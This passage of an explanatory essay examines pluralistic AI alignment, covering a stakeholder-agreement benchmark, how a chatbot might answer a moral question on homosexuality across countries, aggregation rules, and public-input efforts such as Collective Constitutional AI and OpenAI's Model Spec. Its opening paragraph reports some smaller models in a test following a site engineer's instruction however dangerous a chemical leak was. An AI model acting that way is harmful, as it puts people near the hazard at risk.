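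The scores do not depend on which side a model takes. When the customer asked about personal data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time, while in 85 to 90 per cent of runs Kimi K2.6 followed the company's instruction to withhold them, yet they scored 0.81 and 0.80. This neutrality also limits what the test can show. Several smaller models did what the site engineer asked however bad the chemical leak was, which raised their scores. A consistently callous model could score just as well, provided it gave way when everyone involved agreed.

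Libert and colleagues say that Pareto viability is their only normative commitment, and they concede that people could dispute whom they count as stakeholders and legitimate authorities. In the most serious version of the leak, the chemicals threaten a nearby school. If the pupils' parents count as stakeholders, unanimity is harder to reach, and fewer cases have an answer the test can score.

The other three properties also involve moral choices. Stability requires someone to decide that the differences between two wordings don't matter, and monotonicity requires someone to decide what makes a case more serious. An agent that tosses a coin between two patients with an equal claim to one organ scores 0 on decisiveness, although many people would call that the only fair procedure.

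## Deciding how an AI should act where populations disagree

Someone in Indonesia asks a chatbot, "Is homosexuality wrong?" In Pew's survey, 93 per cent of Indonesians called homosexuality morally unacceptable, compared with 5 per cent of Swedes. If the person only wants to know what Indonesians think, the chatbot can give the Indonesian figure. But the person may be a gay teenager or a worried parent who wants to know what to think, and the developer has to decide what the chatbot should tell them.

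| Option | The chatbot's answer |
|---|---|
| Follow the local majority | Yes, it is wrong |
| Use one worldwide average | The same answer as in every other country |
| Present the range of reasonable views | Some people condemn it and others don't, for these reasons |
| Let users or communities steer | Whatever follows from the outlook they choose |
| Keep a common minimum and vary the rest | People here mostly condemn it, but nobody should attack or imprison someone for being gay |

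### Following a majority or an average

The case for following the local majority is that a foreign company has no right to correct a whole country's morals. Indonesians know their own religions and customs better than engineers in California do. This is a good argument for questions such as how to address an elder or what to bring to a funeral, because following the local norm does nobody much harm.

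A chatbot that condemns homosexuality harms a minority. A gay teenager who trusts the chatbot and is told he is doing wrong may be afraid to ask anyone for help, while people who condemn homosexuality lose little if the chatbot doesn't agree with them. The majority also hasn't authorised the chatbot to give that answer, because Pew asked people what they found morally acceptable and didn't ask what a chatbot should tell other people's children.

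A worldwide average prevents one country's prejudices from deciding how a chatbot treats the people who live there. But the developer has to choose how to weight the countries. Suppose she averages only Indonesia and Sweden, and the chatbot follows the majority on whether homosexuality is wrong. If each country counts equally, 49 per cent condemn it and the chatbot answers no. If each person counts equally, the figure rises to about 90 per cent, because Indonesia has roughly 285 million people and Sweden has 10 or 11 million. The chatbot then answers yes in both Stockholm and Jakarta.

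### Three forms of pluralism

A chatbot can also represent the disagreement instead of settling it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to do this.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if some evidence supports it, though not conclusively, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A developer may also rule out some of these answers, for instance for safety reasons.

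This leaves the decision to the person asking. The parent hears how different religious and secular traditions argue, and the teenager may learn for the first time that some believers see nothing wrong with him. But the chatbot also presents the view that he is a bad person as one of several reasonable views. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen range of answers can create a false balance, and suggest stating how much support each answer has.

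To find the window, they suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers, and then polling people on which answers are reasonable, keeping those that reach a minimum level of support. The method is meant to show a range of views, but if each country is treated as its own population, it can return only the majority's answer. Suppose the minimum is 10 per cent, and the developer simply uses Pew's figures for each country. In Indonesia, 93 per cent of people called homosexuality unacceptable, so the chatbot would present only condemnation. In Sweden, it would leave condemnation out.

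A steerable model answers from whatever perspective someone selects, such as a religion, a culture or a school of philosophy. An Indonesian Muslim can ask what his own tradition teaches, and a gay Christian can ask how churches that accept gay couples read the Bible. Users therefore don't have to accept a morality designed for the average user. The developer still has to decide which perspectives to allow. Sorensen and colleagues point out that broad perspectives can reduce a complicated group to a stereotype.

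It also matters who chooses the perspective the AI is steered towards. If a school or a ministry chooses it, the teenager gets the local majority's answer again, and he may not know that anyone has made that choice. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation, which steers a model to a particular user's values, as a form of steerable pluralism. But a chatbot that guessed those values from the user's location would also give him the majority's answer, even though he hadn't asked for it.

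A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would:

probability that the model gives answer *y* = share of the population that gives answer *y*.

A model whose answers matched the distribution of opinion in Indonesia would tell about 93 of every 100 people that homosexuality is unacceptable and give the other seven a different answer. This is useful for trying out a survey or simulating a population, but it means the moral advice a person gets depends on chance. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the model would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are, and that a general chatbot has no obvious target population.

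All three forms therefore leave open whose views the model should represent. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that researchers always state this separately from the form of pluralism they aim for. It also points to a neglected combination, in which a model presents the range of views *within* a group. For the Indonesian question, the model could explain how Muslim scholars differ, which would be more informative and less of a caricature than a single "Muslim view".

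*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports training one small model to present several perspectives by itself. An earlier system used a general model, separate models for different communities, and another model to summarise their views.

### A common minimum

The last option is to fix a few principles everywhere and let the rest vary. The chatbot could describe Indonesian opinion accurately and explain religious teaching to anyone who asks, but it would never threaten gay people, help anyone find and expose them, or withhold safety information from them. This protects gay people where they most need protection, and still lets Indonesians and Swedes get different answers on many other subjects.

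Human rights are the usual candidate for a minimum standard across populations, but critics have long objected that they are Western norms presented as universal. The American Anthropological Association raised this worry in 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No country voted against the Declaration in 1948, but eight abstained, and much of Africa and Asia had no vote because it was still under colonial rule.

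The objection is especially strong here because the Declaration doesn't mention sexual orientation. In 1994 the UN Human Rights Committee decided that a Tasmanian law against sex between men violated the right to privacy. But the UN Human Rights Council's first resolution on violence and discrimination based on sexual orientation, in 2011, passed by only 23 votes to 19, so a developer who includes gay rights in the minimum can't claim that all governments agree.

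But governments don't speak for everyone they govern, and a gay Indonesian may want the protection his government rejects. A principle that began in one culture can also be right for people in others. Neither reply shows how much the minimum should contain. A ban on helping people commit violence is easy to defend almost anywhere, but it would allow the chatbot to tell the teenager that he is sinful. Forbidding that too would protect him better but meet far more resistance.

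### Fair procedures instead of true values

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020) that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory. He thinks that even if there is a true theory, people will go on disagreeing about it, and building one side's theory into a powerful technology would impose it on everyone else.

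He considers three ways to find principles that people who disagree could accept. People might support the same principle for different reasons, as when a Muslim and an atheist both oppose torture. They might choose principles from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will be. Or they might combine their views through voting or discussion. Behind the veil, someone who could turn out to be a gay teenager in Jakarta would be reluctant to let the majority decide how a chatbot answers him. The same person could turn out to be a devout parent, so they would also want the chatbot to describe religious teaching respectfully.

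Gabriel and Geoff Keeling develop the argument in "A Matter of Principle?" (2025). They criticise two common goals for AI, doing what its user intends and being helpful, honest and harmless. In their view, neither goal gives enough guidance when people's interests conflict, and neither justifies the system's behaviour to everyone it affects. They want AI to follow principles that come out of a fair process, and those principles may differ from one setting to another.

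Unlike a company's private judgement, a fair process gives the people who lose a reason to accept the result. But people also disagree about what is fair. Treating the teenager's claims as equal to everyone else's already rejects the view of those who think he has no claim to live as he wants. The process also needs rules about who takes part, which raises Baum's question of standing again. Gabriel and Keeling's approach therefore relies on some moral commitments, though fewer than a complete moral theory would need.

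### How the aggregation rule changes the result

Even if everyone agrees on whose views to count, the outcome can depend on how those views are combined. Suppose five Indonesians, including Eko, who is gay, rate three possible rules for the chatbot from 0 (unacceptable) to 10 (ideal). The ratings are invented.

| | Adi | Budi | Citra | Dewi | Eko | Mean | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
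| Follow the local majority | 9 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 5.6 | **8** | 0 |
| Present the range of views | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | **5.8** | 7 | 2 |
| Keep a common minimum | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5.4 | 4 | **4** |

Comparing mean ratings favours presenting the range of views. Comparing median (middle) ratings favours the local majority. A rule that protects the worst-off person compares the lowest ratings and favours the common minimum.

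The median doesn't reflect how badly the losers fare, so the local majority would still win if Dewi had also given it a 0. The mean takes her rating into account, but depends on the mix of people. If a sixth person with the same views as Eko joined, the common minimum would have the highest mean (5.8, against 5.2 for the range of views), and the range of views would have the highest median.

Protecting the worst-off person gives a lot of power to anyone willing to exaggerate. If Adi lowered his rating of the common minimum from 4 to 1, the range of views would win, because its lowest rating is 2. The rule also doesn't always favour the minority. Under the common minimum, the least satisfied people are Adi, Budi and Citra. A developer who wants to protect Eko from serious harm should compare how each rule would affect people's safety as well as how much they like it.

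### Attempts to include more people

Mitchell Gordon and colleagues made the choice of raters explicit in *Jury Learning* (2022). Their model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a comment. A moderator then specifies a jury, for example 12 people of whom six are women and four are Black. The system repeatedly draws annotators who match, combines each jury's predicted ratings, and takes the median result. Juries designed by 18 moderators of online communities changed 14 per cent of decisions about comments.

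A platform could use this method to give gay people more say over which posts count as anti-gay abuse. Users could see and criticise the make-up of the jury, whereas an ordinary majority label doesn't show who was in the majority. But the jurors are simulated by predicting people's answers from their past ones. They can't hear new arguments, talk to each other or refuse to take part, so they lack much of what gives a real jury its authority.

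*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang and colleagues, describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers during training.

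About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public version did about as well as one trained on Anthropic's in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, and showed less bias across nine social categories. This is good evidence that public input needn't make a model worse. But the researchers had looked for statements that both of the participants' main opinion groups supported, which tends to leave out the questions that divided them most. Indonesians affected by the result also had no vote.

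OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a wider exercise, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. Roughly a third of the participants were in the United States. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

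People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time, but this figure is hard to judge without a chance level and a noise ceiling. The biggest gaps were on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model used these gaps to propose changes to the rules. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

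OpenAI took advice from the participants but made the decision itself. It didn't ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it acknowledges that a heavily automated process may not have enough legitimacy. All the participants had to read English. OpenAI also concentrated on preferences that the crowd shared, and says that where cultures are divided "no single default will satisfy everyone", which applies to the Indonesian question.

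### Keeping disagreement in the training data

A developer who trains a model on people's ratings also has to choose how to combine them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared several methods. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Each of the 1,761 answers had at least two raters, and about three on average. The raters disagreed to some extent in about 85 per cent of cases.

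The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, combined in five ways, and measured how much less toxic the models' answers became.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| The first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

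Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

The first conclusion has better support than the second. Training only on unanimous answers discards about 85 per cent of the answers, so a lack of data may explain that model's poor result. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many ratings as keeping one per answer, which may explain some of its advantage. But training on the average did almost as well with only one number per answer. Unlike a majority vote, an average moves when a minority gives very different ratings.

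Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 per cent of the time. Lower toxicity scores don't show that the groups who supplied the ratings felt better represented, since those groups didn't judge the trained models. A chatbot could politely tell the Indonesian teenager that he is sinful and still receive a low toxicity score.

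In a related experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on the ratings of one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than those trained on men's, by 0.035 points. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. The choice of raters affects a model's behaviour, but these differences can't show whose judgement is better. GPT-4o-mini's scores may match some groups' idea of emotional awareness more closely than others'.

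### OpenAI's rule on moral questions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines several of the five options. It says that on a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally explain the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. The model should clearly state that fundamental human rights violations are wrong, for example when asked whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal. Users and developers can ask the model to argue for a particular viewpoint.

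OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to this rule in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates, but both updates also included small edits that the notes don't describe.

Under this rule, the chatbot would probably answer the Indonesian question with a range of views. If the person asked whether the state should imprison gay people, the answer would depend on whether that counts as a fundamental human rights violation, and the examples of genocide and slavery don't settle this. The *Model Spec* also requires the model to give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them. Acceptance of homosexuality is low in Indonesia and high in Sweden, so the balance of the answer depends on which public's views the model uses to judge acceptance.

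OpenAI says that adapting its own products, such as ChatGPT, to a country shouldn't override the rule on moral questions, except to comply with the law. The exception matters for the teenager, because a government could ban any favourable description of homosexuality. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws, but that wouldn't give him the missing information.

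The people who shaped these rules were mostly OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that dozens of people directly contributed text, that anyone at the company can propose changes, and that staff from several departments approve the final version. Staff also consider public feedback, and the September 2025 update included some improvements from the exercise with 1,000 people. The rules also serve the company's own interests, since one of their three stated goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm.

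OpenAI says it doesn't train its models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a sensible reason for restraint, but OpenAI still makes a moral judgement when it decides that slavery has one acceptable answer and euthanasia has several, even if most people would agree. It accepts that intelligence alone can't settle such trade-offs, and publishing the rules at least lets outsiders see where it has drawn the line and object.

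### Decisions that need someone with authority

Ratings can help a developer choose between these options if she asks people to rate possible answers, not just homosexuality itself. Some Indonesians who condemn homosexuality may still want a chatbot to stay neutral.

| What ratings can show | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|
| How many people in each group would accept each answer | Whose acceptance counts, and how much |
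| Which views people hold, and how common they are | Which views are reasonable enough to present |
| Whether believers find the account of their religion fair | Whether the chatbot should take a side |
| How distressing or dangerous gay people expect an answer to be | How much risk to them is acceptable |
| How many people support a proposed common minimum | Whether to keep it where most people oppose it |

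The developer needs a person or body with the authority to make the decisions in the second column. Legislatures and courts can set limits for everyone in a country, but if a law endangers a minority, the company must still decide whether to comply, challenge it or withdraw the product. Within those limits, managers can set the rules for their own product. They should publish each decision under their own names, with their reasons, and give people a way to challenge it. A company can also hand some decisions to a randomly selected panel with binding authority, of the kind Coyne describes.

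A panel chosen at random from the Indonesian public would usually include few or no openly gay people. The company could reserve seats for them, but they would still be a minority. The company should therefore decide before the panel meets which protections the panel can't remove, and take responsibility for that decision.
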